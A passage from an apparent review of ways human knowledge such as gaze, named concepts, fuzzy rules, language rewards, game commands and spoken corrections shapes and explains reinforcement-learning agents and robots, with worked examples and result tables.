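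Pani and colleagues used the gaze to train a vision-language-action model. Such a model divides an image into patches and gives each patch an *attention* weight, which affects how much the patch contributes to later calculations. They turned the gaze into a similar set of weights, G, and penalised the difference from the model's own weights, S:

L = L_action + λ KL(G ‖ S)

The robot does not need gaze data once it is trained. Over 18 real tasks with 100 trials each, the success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, with gains on every task. The gain was 25 percentage points for putting a cup on a plate, but only 3 for hitting a nail with a hammer. On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty and the source of the target.

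| Target for the model's attention | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5 |
| Human gaze, λ = 0.001 | 73.5 |
| Human gaze, λ = 0.01 | 58.0 |
| Human gaze, λ = 10 | 38.0 |
| Regions picked by a saliency program | 67.2 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 |
| All patches equally | 49.5 |

A program that guesses which regions stand out gave 7.7 points, just over half of the 14-point gain, without recording anyone's eyes. Human gaze still did best on every task, even though some of its targets were guesses too. The operator sees one camera at a time, so software has to find the point the operator is looking at in the other images. In a check on five tasks, it found the point for 71% of targets on one wrist camera and 79% on the other. When it fails, the training target defaults to the centre of the image.

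Pushing an agent strongly towards human attention harms its performance, as it did when the Atari agents had to match the trainer's boxes. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a weak penalty worked best, a moderate one gave about the same success as no gaze (82.2%), and a strong one cut success to 41.6%. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses gaze to stop imitation agents from relying on misleading cues, gives two likely reasons: even experts sometimes look at distractions, and a network that kept only the information needed to predict gaze would lack other information it needs to choose an action.

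All these gaze studies use imitation learning, so they do not show that gaze would help an agent that learns from reward. They also do little for explainability. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) points out that such methods leave the neural policy opaque. It instead uses gaze to guide which symbolic facts a perception module extracts from the scene. Pani and colleagues show attention maps in which the model trained with gaze focuses on the button of a rice cooker, while the ordinary model's attention is spread out. But they trained the model's attention to match human gaze, so the match is weak evidence that the button determines the action.

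### Policies that act on named concepts

Named concepts can become part of the policy itself. A *concept predictor* g turns the state into facts that people have named, and a second network f chooses the action from those facts alone:

π(s) = f(g(s))

Researchers call this a *concept bottleneck*. On the grid, g might output the positions of the agent and the key, and whether the door is open. A person can read these intermediate facts, correct any that are wrong, and let f choose again.

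The concept predictor has to learn from labelled states. Earlier methods trained g and f together and assumed that a label was available for every state the agent visited, which can mean millions of labels. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, cut this to a few hundred or a few thousand. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy plays, and LICORICE keeps a random sample of the states it visits, because consecutive states are nearly identical.
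2. Five concept predictors, trained on the labels so far, each predict the concepts in those states. LICORICE requests labels where they disagree most. If three predict that the door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.
3. The main concept predictor trains on all the labels collected so far.
4. LICORICE freezes this predictor and trains f on reward. The improved policy reaches new states, and the next round collects labels for those.

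The table compares LICORICE with an earlier method that has unlimited labels and with a version of LICORICE that takes its labels from the language model GPT-4o. It gives reward as a percentage of what an agent earns when it receives the true concepts.

| Task | Labelled states, earlier method | Labelled states, LICORICE | Reward, LICORICE (%) | Reward with GPT-4o's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
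| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 million | 500 | 100 | 6 |
| Key and door on a grid | 4 million | 300 | 99 | 83 |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 1 million | 300 | 99 | 88 |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 100 | 22 |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | 100 | 13 |

Ye and colleagues took the labels in these experiments from the games' code or memory rather than from people, to simulate a person who never makes mistakes. Each labelled state needs a value for every concept, so labelling 300 states in the key-and-door task, which has 12 concepts, takes 3,600 answers. GPT-4o got about 30% of the values wrong on that task and 87% wrong in Pong, where it had to read exact positions and speeds from the images. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may label much better.

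An agent can also earn high reward while displaying incorrect concepts. With only 1,000 labelled states in Pong, the agent earned 99% of the reward but got 65% of its concept values wrong. Many of these errors were probably near misses, since some concepts have hundreds of possible values and Ye and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct. With GPT-4o's labels, the agent got 71% of the values wrong and earned just 13% of the reward. The error rate alone therefore does not show whether a mistake affects the agent's reward or matters to someone reading its concepts.

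### What a bottleneck costs and reveals

Ye and colleagues measured reward against an agent that also acts on concepts, so their results do not show how much the bottleneck itself reduces reward. Other studies compare agents that have a bottleneck with unrestricted networks and find little or no loss in performance. *Prism* (2026) found no measurable loss in playing Go. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), agents with a bottleneck performed as well as ordinary ones as long as training did not put too much weight on predicting the concepts correctly.

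*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) presents SCoBots, agents whose decisions people can read at every step from the objects to the action. A SCoBot starts from a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. Functions written by people then calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns by reinforcement learning to act on these relations, and the VIPER algorithm turns it into a decision tree, which runs the agent. In one skiing scene, the tree steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

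SCoBots scored slightly better than ordinary deep agents on five of nine Atari games and about as well on the other four. Concepts alone don't explain these scores, because people also guided SCoBots by removing irrelevant concepts and adding rewards. At skiing, both SCoBots and the ordinary agents did worse than random play, but SCoBots reached human scores when given extra rewards for approaching the flags and going fast.

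The clearest benefit came in Pong, where the decision tree of an unguided SCoBot showed that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, both the SCoBot and the ordinary deep agents dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made the deep agents appear to be playing for sensible reasons.

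To fix the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent could play with or without a visible opponent. This is good evidence that human knowledge can improve both explainability and performance, because people found a fault by reading the policy, confirmed it by changing the game and corrected it using the same concepts. The researchers found a different problem in Kangaroo, where the agent stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys because this earned more points than rescuing the baby kangaroo. When they added a reward for getting closer to the baby, the agent completed the level.

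SCoBots depend on a nearly perfect list of objects, which Delfosse and colleagues read from the game's memory. They simulated a worse detector by dropping 5% of the objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels, and performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. They ran this test on the neural-network version of the agent, not the readable tree. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) builds a similar agent whose object detector learns without labels. Some games also need concepts that a list of objects cannot express, such as the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

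Someone also has to choose the concepts. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice. If the concept "holds the key" is missing on the grid, the agent cannot distinguish standing at the door with the key from standing there without it. Their algorithm measures how much such a confusion matters by the largest difference in action values between the two states:

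D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

If "use" has a value of 0.70 with the key and 0.40 without it, and no other action differs more, D is 0.30. The algorithm picks a limited number of concepts that keep the total difference between confused states small. Raman and colleagues prove that the loss in return is at most 2ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest D among confused states. With ε = 0.30 and γ = 0.95, this bound allows a loss of up to 240 on a grid where the return cannot exceed 1. The bound is far too loose to be useful here, but D can still be a good guide for choosing concepts.

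Their experiments show that a poor set of concepts limits an agent's performance. On a scale from 0 to 100, an agent balancing a pole could not score above 38 with two concepts. With three concepts and predictors that were 95% accurate, it scored 77. When the true concept values were available, automatic selection beat the simpler selection methods on four of five tasks, including by 28% on a key-and-door task and by 44% on a simulation of insulin dosing. Automatic selection did poorly in Pong.

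### Correcting concepts, and what leaks past them

If the agent stands in front of an open door but the predictor outputs "closed", a person can change that one value. Ye and colleagues show examples from the key-and-door task in which this correction alone changes the agent's action. On several tasks, they also randomly changed 20% of the concept values, which greatly reduced the reward. The reward rose as they restored the true values one concept at a time. When Raman and colleagues corrected a random half of the concepts, the agent earned the highest reward if the algorithm had chosen the set of concepts. A computer simulated the person in both studies, so neither shows whether people would notice the wrong values in time.

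Changing a concept also tests whether it affects the action. In *Prism*, replacing the current concept with another changed the action in 69.4% of 2,500 cases. The remaining cases do not prove that the concept was irrelevant, since the same move may be best under both concepts. One concept was active in only 15.4% of positions, but replacing the agent's moves in those positions with random ones cut its win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%.

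Some agents learn their own concepts, which people then try to name. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) links one such concept to a particular enemy in a team combat game. Its activation falls as the enemy gets further away and drops sharply when the enemy dies. In a separate test of three other concepts, holding one at 0 or 1 for a whole game cut the win rate from 100% to between 0% and 70%, over ten games per setting. These concepts affect play, but when people name a concept by looking for a matching pattern, it may also respond to something they did not check.

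Even when people choose the names beforehand, a concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call *leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that a network often encodes extra information about the input in its concept values during training because this improves its results. On the grid, the predictor might output 0.91 for "door open" when a hazard is on the left and 0.97 when it is on the right. A person reads both as "open", while f uses the difference to avoid the hazard. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the more general point that a value that predicts a concept may also contain other information. They add a loss that penalises this other information.

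*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model has beyond what the true concepts allow:

Λ = max(accuracy − best possible accuracy with the true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 80% correct decisions and the model gets 88% right, the leakage is 8 percentage points. Leakage also makes corrections risky. In the grid example, if a person changes 0.91 to exactly 1, the value no longer carries information about the hazard, and the agent may walk into it even though the correction was right.

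*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* used this effect to test for leakage by replacing every predicted concept with its true value while the agents played. Reward fell slightly, which suggests a small amount of leakage. LICORICE makes leakage less likely by freezing the concept predictor while f learns from reward, so reward cannot train the predictor to encode extra information. Chen and colleagues froze their instruction generator in much the same way. For concepts with a fixed set of values, f also receives only the most likely value, so it cannot distinguish 0.91 from 0.97.

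*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. People rarely name everything that matters, and a model that strictly follows an incomplete list will perform badly, like the pole-balancing agent with two concepts. The paper favours designs in which a person can correct a concept without erasing the extra information. This is reasonable if the goal is an accurate agent that accepts corrections. But someone who wants to know why the agent acted will find only part of the reason in the list of concepts, and won't be able to tell from the list that anything is missing.

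### Written rules and a network that adjusts them

People can also write down what to do as if–then rules, but these are usually vague. A driving instructor may say to steer left when the car is far to the right, without saying how far is "far". *Fuzzy logic* handles this by letting a statement be partly true. In an example from *KoGuN* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2020), a deviation x from the middle of the road is "large" to the degree 0.5x − 1, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A deviation of 3 is large to the degree 0.5, and one of 4 or more is fully large.

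KoGuN's policy combines such rules with a neural network. For the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Zhang and colleagues wrote six rules. Taking the negative direction as left, one of them is: if the pole leans left and its tip is moving left, push the cart left. The strength of a rule with two conditions is

w = β · min(β₁μ₁, β₂μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the degrees to which the conditions are true, β₁ and β₂ are weights on the conditions, and β is the weight on the whole rule. All the weights start at 1 and change during training. If "leans left" is true to the degree 0.8 and "moving left" to the degree 0.5, the rule starts with a strength of 0.5. If training raises β to 1.5, the strength becomes 0.75.

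Each action takes the strength of its strongest rule. Suppose the weights are still 1 and no other rule applies, so the rules' preferences p are 0.5 for left and 0 for right. A network, whose own weights depend on the current state, takes these preferences and produces adjusted ones, p′. The final choice depends on a mixture of both:

action ~ softmax[(w₁p + w₂p′) / 0.1], with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The rules' share, w₁, falls steadily from 0.7 at the start of training to 0.1 at the end. Suppose the network's adjusted preferences are 0.3 for left and 0.6 for right, and that these preferences, the rule and its weights all stay the same. At the start, the mixture is 0.44 for left and 0.18 for right, so the agent pushes left 93% of the time. By the end, the mixture is 0.32 for left and 0.54 for right, so the agent pushes right 90% of the time.

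Zhang and colleagues tested KoGuN on a pole-balancing task, two versions of a lunar landing task and the game Flappy Bird. It learned with far fewer updates than PPO alone, even though the rules played poorly by themselves. They then gave the reward in the pole-balancing task only every 50, 100 or 250 steps. As the delay grew, PPO alone hardly learned anything, while KoGuN still found effective policies. Rules with trainable weights also worked better than fixed ones on this task. These results suggest that even rough rules can help an agent reach its first rewards, as demonstrations do.

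Qing and colleagues present KoGuN as an explainable policy, arguing that the rule weights show how each piece of human knowledge influences the agent's decisions and that the network only "slightly" adjusts the result. But by the end of training, 90% of the mixture comes from the network, which can reverse what the rules recommend. The network's output depends partly on the rules' preferences, so the rules may have more influence than their 10% share suggests, but there is no direct way to tell how much. A high weight therefore shows that a rule counts strongly relative to the other rules, but not that it determines the action.

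The policy is therefore most readable at the start of training, when it plays worst. Zhang and colleagues aimed to speed up learning and did not test explainability. They plotted how well the rules played alone as their weights changed, but not how often the rules and the full policy chose the same action. If the two agreed in nearly every state, the rules would summarize the trained agent well, and an observer could learn from the remaining states where not to trust the rules.

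Rules can also limit what an agent does. Qing and colleagues mention work that encodes traffic laws as fuzzy rules to constrain a self-driving vehicle. If the rest of the policy cannot override such a rule, an observer can rely on it without understanding how the rest works. In KoGuN, however, the network can override its rules.

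## Letting the agent take commands

A command applies to one situation, unlike a rule, which applies whenever its conditions hold. Suppose someone tells the agent on the grid to fetch the key. A program can reward the agent for following the command, or the policy can take the sentence as an input when choosing actions. The system can also store the sentence with the scene that prompted it, and later train the agent to produce the right instruction without help. A reward disappears after it changes the network, but an instruction stays visible if the policy reads it while acting.

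### Turning a sentence into reward

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney introduced LEARN in 2019 to help agents that face sparse rewards. The person writes the sentence before training, so it is closer to advice than to a live order. A classifier estimates whether the agent's actions so far match the sentence. It learns this from clips of human play paired with written descriptions, some of them deliberately mismatched. It receives the proportion of each action, such as 60% "left" and 20% "jump", but not the screen. LEARN turns the estimate into a score,

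Φ = P(related) − P(unrelated)

and at each step rewards the agent with γ times the new score minus the old one.

For the sentence "go left to the key", the classifier might put the chance of a match at 70% after a few moves to the left, so the score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Another step left raises the chance to 80% and the score to 0.6. With γ = 0.95, that step earns 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.17. If the agent then turns round and the chance drops to 50%, the score falls to zero and the agent loses 0.6.

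Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. For the same amount of play, agents with the language reward completed the tasks 60% more often on average than agents without it. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extended the method to video and reported more successes than LEARN on 15 tasks in the same game.

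### Why the reward is a difference

An agent rewarded with the score itself, or with a fixed bonus for each useful step, can learn to collect that reward and ignore the task. Suppose the agent on the grid gets 0.1 whenever it steps onto the square beside the door. If it steps on and off forever, it gets 0.1 every second action, a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 1.03. Crafting the item can never return more than 1, so the best policy is now to keep stepping on and off that square. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in loops to collect its extra reward.

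Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Someone assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. If the square beside the door has a potential of 0.1 and its neighbours have zero, the agent receives a reward of 0.095 for stepping onto the square and a penalty of 0.1 for stepping off. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.095 as well, and the agent gains nothing by stepping on and off repeatedly.

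The same cancellation happens on a useful route. Suppose the agent stands next to the key, twelve actions from the finished item, and the potential is 0.5 while it holds the key and zero otherwise, including at the end. Picking up the key adds 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 to the reward. Each of the next ten actions subtracts 0.025, because the agent still holds the key but the potential is discounted. The final action subtracts 0.5. Discounted to the start, these deductions total exactly 0.475, so the extra reward over the whole attempt is zero. If the agent first wastes two actions, the same amounts arrive two steps later and still cancel. The two returns therefore stay at 0.57 and 0.51, and picking up the key at once is still the better choice. However, the agent now receives a signal as soon as it picks up the key, instead of after twelve correct actions.

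In general, the extra rewards along any path of T steps add up to

Σ γᵏ[γΦ(sₖ₊₁) − Φ(sₖ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential added at one step is subtracted at the next. If the last term on the path is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. All the action values in a state fall by the same amount, so their order does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other extra reward that depends only on the current step is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

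Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with its action values set to Φ(s) instead of zero. The potential therefore works like a first guess, which experience corrects if it is wrong. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) warns against assuming that this exact equivalence carries over from tables of values to neural networks.

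*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition normally subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the final state to subtract its potential. Suppose that the potential is 0.8 while the agent holds the key, and that a hazard beside the key ends the attempt. If the potential stays at 0.8 when the agent hits the hazard, picking up the key and walking into the hazard earns 0.95² × 0.8 = 0.72. Crafting the item, which leaves the potential at zero, earns 0.57. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end removes the problem, but then every attempt that misses the goal has the same total return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end for this reason, giving up the guarantee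 to try to speed up learning.

LEARN's reward has the right form, but its potential depends on the agent's past actions as well as its current state. The sum still cancels along every path, and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar proof for potentials that depend on past states. Bahrpeyma adds that the guarantee then applies to a state that includes everything the potential depends on, which for LEARN means the record of past actions. A network that receives only the current screen lacks that record, so the same screen can come with different extra rewards, which makes the network's value estimates noisier. LEARN's formula also does not set the potential to zero when an attempt ends. LEARN meets the conditions if this step is added and past actions are counted as part of the state.

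### When a language reward slows learning

Even with this guarantee about which policy is best, an agent can take far too long to find that policy. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) tested this in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge with instructions from game forums. Their main comparison agent had a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching states it had not seen before. They added language rewards from a network trained on 5,000 annotated clips, and from a program that compared the agent's path with known correct ones. The learning score in the table is higher when an agent succeeds earlier and more often during training.

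| Training | Learning score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | All failed | 0 |
| Language reward for exact matches | 0.287 | 100 |
| Curiosity | 0.550 | 100 |
| Curiosity and language reward for exact matches | 0.608 | 100 |
| The same, but also rewarding partial matches in the right order | 0.183 | 73.3 |
| The same, but rewarding partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7 |
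| Curiosity and language reward from the trained network | 0.069 | 16.7 |

An agent with a language reward does much better than one that has only the game's reward. But it does only slightly better than a curious agent when the language reward is perfect, and much worse when the reward is realistic. Huang and colleagues think that language rewards succeeded in earlier work because they were compared with weak agents. In one easier room, agents with language rewards learned faster than the curious agent, so the harm depends on the task.

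Partial matches are the main problem. When the order of instructions did not count, the agent kept earning reward for the last one, "walk left to the door", and stayed by a door it could not open without the key. LEARN's classifier can make the same mistake, since the proportions of actions do not record their order. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also finds that rewards from vision-language models more often reward the wrong behaviour than fail to reward the right one, and that rewarding the wrong behaviour is potentially more harmful.

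Even an accurate instruction can hinder an agent. The curious agent found it could jump straight off a ledge, but the instruction was to climb down the ladder. Leaving intermediate steps out of the instructions did no significant harm, but leaving out what to do at each place made learning slower and less reliable.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds on this idea by using a vision-language model to help set the potential, which can keep changing during training. A poor potential can slow the agent's learning, but it cannot change which policy is best.

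None of this makes the trained policy much easier to understand. Plotting LEARN's score over an attempt could show when the agent's actions stopped matching the instruction, but not why, because the policy doesn't take the instruction as input.

### Commands as an input: MCC

A policy that takes commands as input can respond to them during play. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, built such agents for *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players coordinate by dragging signals onto a small map. Existing agents fought better than strong players but could neither receive nor send these signals.

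The system, MCC, turns every signal into a command with a place, an event and a time limit, such as going to the dragon and attacking it until it is dead. It divides the map into 144 squares. It allows 20 seconds for each command because recorded players finished 80% of theirs within that time. MCC uses three networks, which Gao and colleagues trained one after another.

The command network proposes a command for each agent. It learned by supervised training on recorded games of the top 1% of players. A program created the training labels from each player's position 20 seconds later, not from signals that players sent. Gao and colleagues describe the network's output as the commands that people send, but it learned where good players go next, which may differ from what they would ask a teammate to do.

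The executor carries a command out. Gao and colleagues started with WuKong, an existing agent for the game, and trained it further by reinforcement learning as agents played against each other. Besides the game's rewards, the executor earned a reward for getting closer to the commanded place:

r = (distance before the step) − (distance after the step)

This reward resembles potential-based shaping, with a higher potential nearer the target. But it is not deducted when the 20 seconds are up, so an agent that walks ten squares to its target keeps all ten units. The reward can therefore change the best policy. This is intentional, since the agent should follow the command even if staying put would earn more of the game's own rewards.

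The weight on this reward sets how obedient the agent is. At the chosen weight, the executor completed 82% of its commands and won about half its games against the best existing agents. Gao and colleagues could push completion close to 100%, but the win rate then fell sharply because the agent died following bad commands.

The selector decides which command to follow. It looks at all the commands on offer, including the agent's own, and estimates the value of each from

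R = (game reward before arriving) + β × (game reward after arriving)

and from the rewards of later commands. Gao and colleagues set β to 2 because what the agent does at the place matters more than the journey. If going to the dragon brings 0.1 on the way and 0.6 there, it counts as 1.3. Clearing weak enemies nearby might bring 0.5 on the way and 0.1 afterwards, which counts as 0.7, so the agent should go to the dragon. The selector learned in games where agents sent commands to one another. Live players took no part in training any of the three networks and first met the agents in the final test.

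The executor also uses only the place in a person's command, because MCC replaces the event with whatever the agent judges best there. If a player signals an attack on the dragon, the agent should go to the dragon but might fight an enemy hero there instead. Gao and colleagues chose this because designing a separate reward for each of the many possible events would be impractical.

### Playing with people

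Thirty experienced players took part in the test, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. They joined teams with three kinds of agent but weren't told which kind they were playing with. One kind neither sent nor followed commands, another picked a command at random, and the third used the selector. Gao and colleagues slowed the agents' reactions to match those of strong players and stopped them from communicating with each other. The opponents were always five agents that did not communicate.

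| Team | No communication: wins (%) | Random choice: wins (%) | Selector: wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 top-30% player, 4 agents | 23 | 5 | 37 |
| 1 top-1% player, 4 agents | 42 | 28 | 54 |
| 2 top-1% players, 3 agents | 26 | 18 | 39 |
| 3 top-1% players, 2 agents | 8 | 3 | 18 |

The win rate was 10 to 14 percentage points higher with the selector than with no communication in all four kinds of team. Any single difference could be partly due to chance. If each top player played 20 games in the first set-up, divided equally among the three kinds of agent, the win rates of 42% and 54% are based on about 100 games each, and the 12-point gap is less than two standard errors. But chance is a poor explanation for a gain in all four kinds of team. In separate tests without people, agents with the selector also won 57.8% of their games against WuKong, compared with 49.2% for those without communication.

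The random agents followed nearly any command and did far worse than agents that ignored all commands, so the benefit comes from choosing which commands to follow. The selector responded to 73% of the commands from top players and 61% of those from other players. Top players responded to 75% of one another's commands.

Every 20 seconds, one agent could also send a signal to the players. Players responded to 73% to 79% of the signals from agents with the selector, but only 36% to 41% of those from random agents. The agents without communication sent no signals, so some of the extra wins may come from people following the agents' advice. The test did not separate this effect from that of agents taking commands.

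After each game, the players rated their teammates from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). The top players' averages were:

| Question | No communication | Random choice | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reasonably did the agents respond to your commands? | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| How reasonable were the agents' commands? | – | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| Overall preference | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

The other players gave similar ratings. Both groups thought the random agents responded slightly better than the silent ones, but liked them much less overall. Gao and colleagues conclude that players value collaboration but value winning more. This preference for winning is also a reason to treat the other ratings with caution, since players may judge a teammate's decisions more kindly after a win.

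### What the commands explain

Qing and colleagues cite MCC as evidence that human knowledge makes agents more explainable. The direct evidence is these ratings and one analysed scene, in which three commands were available for five heroes. The selector sent two heroes to one place, two to another and the last to a third, which matched how top players ranked the commands. This agreement suggests that the agent shares the players' priorities, at least in that scene. Nobody tested whether players could predict what an agent would do or knew why it had declined a command.

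The 82% completion rate is arguably better evidence than the ratings. Someone who knew which command an agent was following could usually predict where it would be within 20 seconds, and the executor's training made the command affect the agent's movements. But Gao and colleagues measured the rate in games between agents, with commands from the command network. In the human test, a player saw at most one agent's signal every 20 seconds and did not see which command each agent had selected. Displaying the selected command would have been a simple improvement, though it would still leave out the event at the destination and the reason for the choice, which are hidden in the executor and the selector.

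### Correcting a robot by speaking to it

Unlike LEARN and MCC, the two-armed robot in *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) learns from what people say while it is working. Their spoken corrections change what the robot is doing and are also used as training data. The robot has a high-level policy that chooses an instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", about every four seconds, and a low-level policy that turns the instruction and the camera images into movements.

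Operators without a background in robotics or computer science supplied the first recordings. They said aloud what they were about to do and then did it by remote control. Software transcribed their speech, so nobody had to label the videos afterwards. A foot pedal marked whether each remark was a normal instruction or a correction of a mistake. Shi and colleagues removed the part of the recording just before each correction, because a robot trained on it might learn to make the same mistakes.

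Both policies learned from these recordings by behaviour cloning. Spoken corrections then work as follows:

1. The robot works by itself until the person says "stop" and gives an instruction, such as "move a bit to the left".
2. The instruction replaces the high-level policy's choice, and the low-level policy carries it out.
3. The system stores the words with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the person spoke, to allow for reaction time.
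4. The high-level policy trains on the old recordings and the new corrections together. The low-level policy stays frozen.
5. The robot tries again, and the person corrects what is still going wrong.

This is the HG-DAgger procedure, except that the person intervenes with sentences instead of physically taking over. The robot receives no reward and learns entirely by imitation to give itself the instruction that a person would have given.

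The tasks were packing three objects into a small plastic bag, preparing a bag of trail mix and cleaning sticky sweets off a plate. Success depends on how many stages the robot completes, so Shi and colleagues measured its performance at several stages of each task.

| Task | Gain while a person corrects (percentage points) | Gain afterwards, working alone (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a bag | 25–50 | 20–45 |
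| Preparing trail mix | 30–45 | 15–20 |
| Cleaning a plate | 15–25 | 15–25 |

Each figure is based on 20 trials, so a gain of 15 percentage points means three more successes. Before the extra training, the robot almost never corrected itself, even though its recordings contained corrections. Afterwards, it began to produce instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before trying again to grasp something. When wiping the plate, it more often chose to wipe a particular side and covered more of the surface.

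Even when a person chose the instructions live, which approximates an ideal high-level policy, the robot often failed. Shi and colleagues conclude that the low-level policy now limits the system. If the robot cannot carry out "move a bit to the left" precisely, neither better instructions nor training that leaves the low-level policy frozen will fix the problem.

The robot's current instruction is an intermediate step that an observer can read, and replacing it changes what the robot does. The stored corrections are more informative than a log of takeovers because they record in words what the person wanted, but they seldom include the reason. A person might say "Move to the left" because the gripper will miss the object or because it is about to hit the bag. Shi and colleagues did not test whether the instructions helped people predict the robot's movements.

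An agent can learn from a user's words without keeping them in its policy. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), the user stops the robot and explains how it could have done better. A language model then replaces the robot's bad actions in the recording with good ones, and the robot retrains on the edited recording. Success rose by 17.8% on average without anyone touching the robot. But the correction changes only the network's weights, so the policy contains no instruction that an observer could read.

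### Spoken corrections in newer systems

Larger models can follow less literal requests. *Hi Robot* (2025) also puts a high-level model above a low-level one, and both learn by imitation. When a user says "leave the rest" or "I also want a KitKat" halfway through a job, the high-level model changes the instructions it passes down. A single policy without this split did not react to such remarks. RT-H, which accepts typed changes to the robot's next movement, is more limited here because its phrases describe motions, not what the user wants.

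*π0.7* (2026) uses live coaching to teach a robot new tasks, such as putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. A person tells the robot what to do one step at a time, and the developers can then use the coaching to train a high-level policy that gives the instructions itself. The low-level policy must already follow a wide range of instructions, so the person teaches the order of the steps and not the movements.

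A program can also do the coaching. In *CoachSI* (November 2026), a vision-language model watches the robot and repeatedly picks the next instruction from a list of the task's steps, but never controls the robot's movements. The robot then trains on the coached runs, mixed with human demonstrations, and afterwards works from the overall task description alone. In the illustrated example, the robot at first stalled after one step. It finished the task with the coach and, after training, finished it alone in a new scene. The robot keeps the improvement without the coach, but an observer no longer has step-by-step instructions to follow.

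Most of these systems improve by imitating corrected or coached runs, though the term "verbal reinforcement learning" can obscure this. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, applies the term to any agent that uses natural-language feedback to improve its behaviour. This includes Shi and colleagues' robot, although that robot has no reward to maximise. *BEE* (2026) does use reinforcement learning with human corrections on real robots, but people correct the robot's movements and do not speak to it.

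*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) comes closer to combining language with trial and error. It leaves the robot's policy unchanged and searches for sentences that make it perform better, judging each sequence of sentences by

Δ = (performance with the new sentences) − (performance with the original instruction)

A second model then learns to produce the sentences that worked. If a robot succeeds in 50% of attempts when told "clear the table" and in 70% when told "pick up the cup by its handle, then the plate", Δ is 20 percentage points. No person gives these instructions, and the search rewards sentences for their effect on the robot, whether or not they describe the task well. Chen and colleagues saw their crafting agent's language become distorted when training on reward could change it. Here the search starts from a vision-language model's descriptions of what the robot is doing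 and stays close to them, which should keep the sentences readable, but an operator may still not understand why one sentence works better than another.

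## Handling wrong, inconsistent or late human input

Human input helps an agent only if it is right often enough. In the MCC test, agents that followed commands at random did much worse than agents that ignored them. Some training methods treat all human input as correct. RECAP, for example, tags every human correction as good. Other methods estimate how reliable a person is, identify which action a late remark refers to, or infer the goal of a clumsy demonstration.

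### How the faults appear in training

| Fault | Example on the grid | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken advice | The person praises a step away from the key | The agent learns more slowly than it would alone, or settles on a worse route |
| Disagreement | One person praises a route that another criticises | The agent's preference swings back and forth as labels arrive |
| Late feedback | Praise for picking up the key arrives two moves later | The agent repeats whatever it did just before the praise |
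| Weak demonstrator | The person wanders about before finding the key | An agent that copies stops improving at about the person's level |
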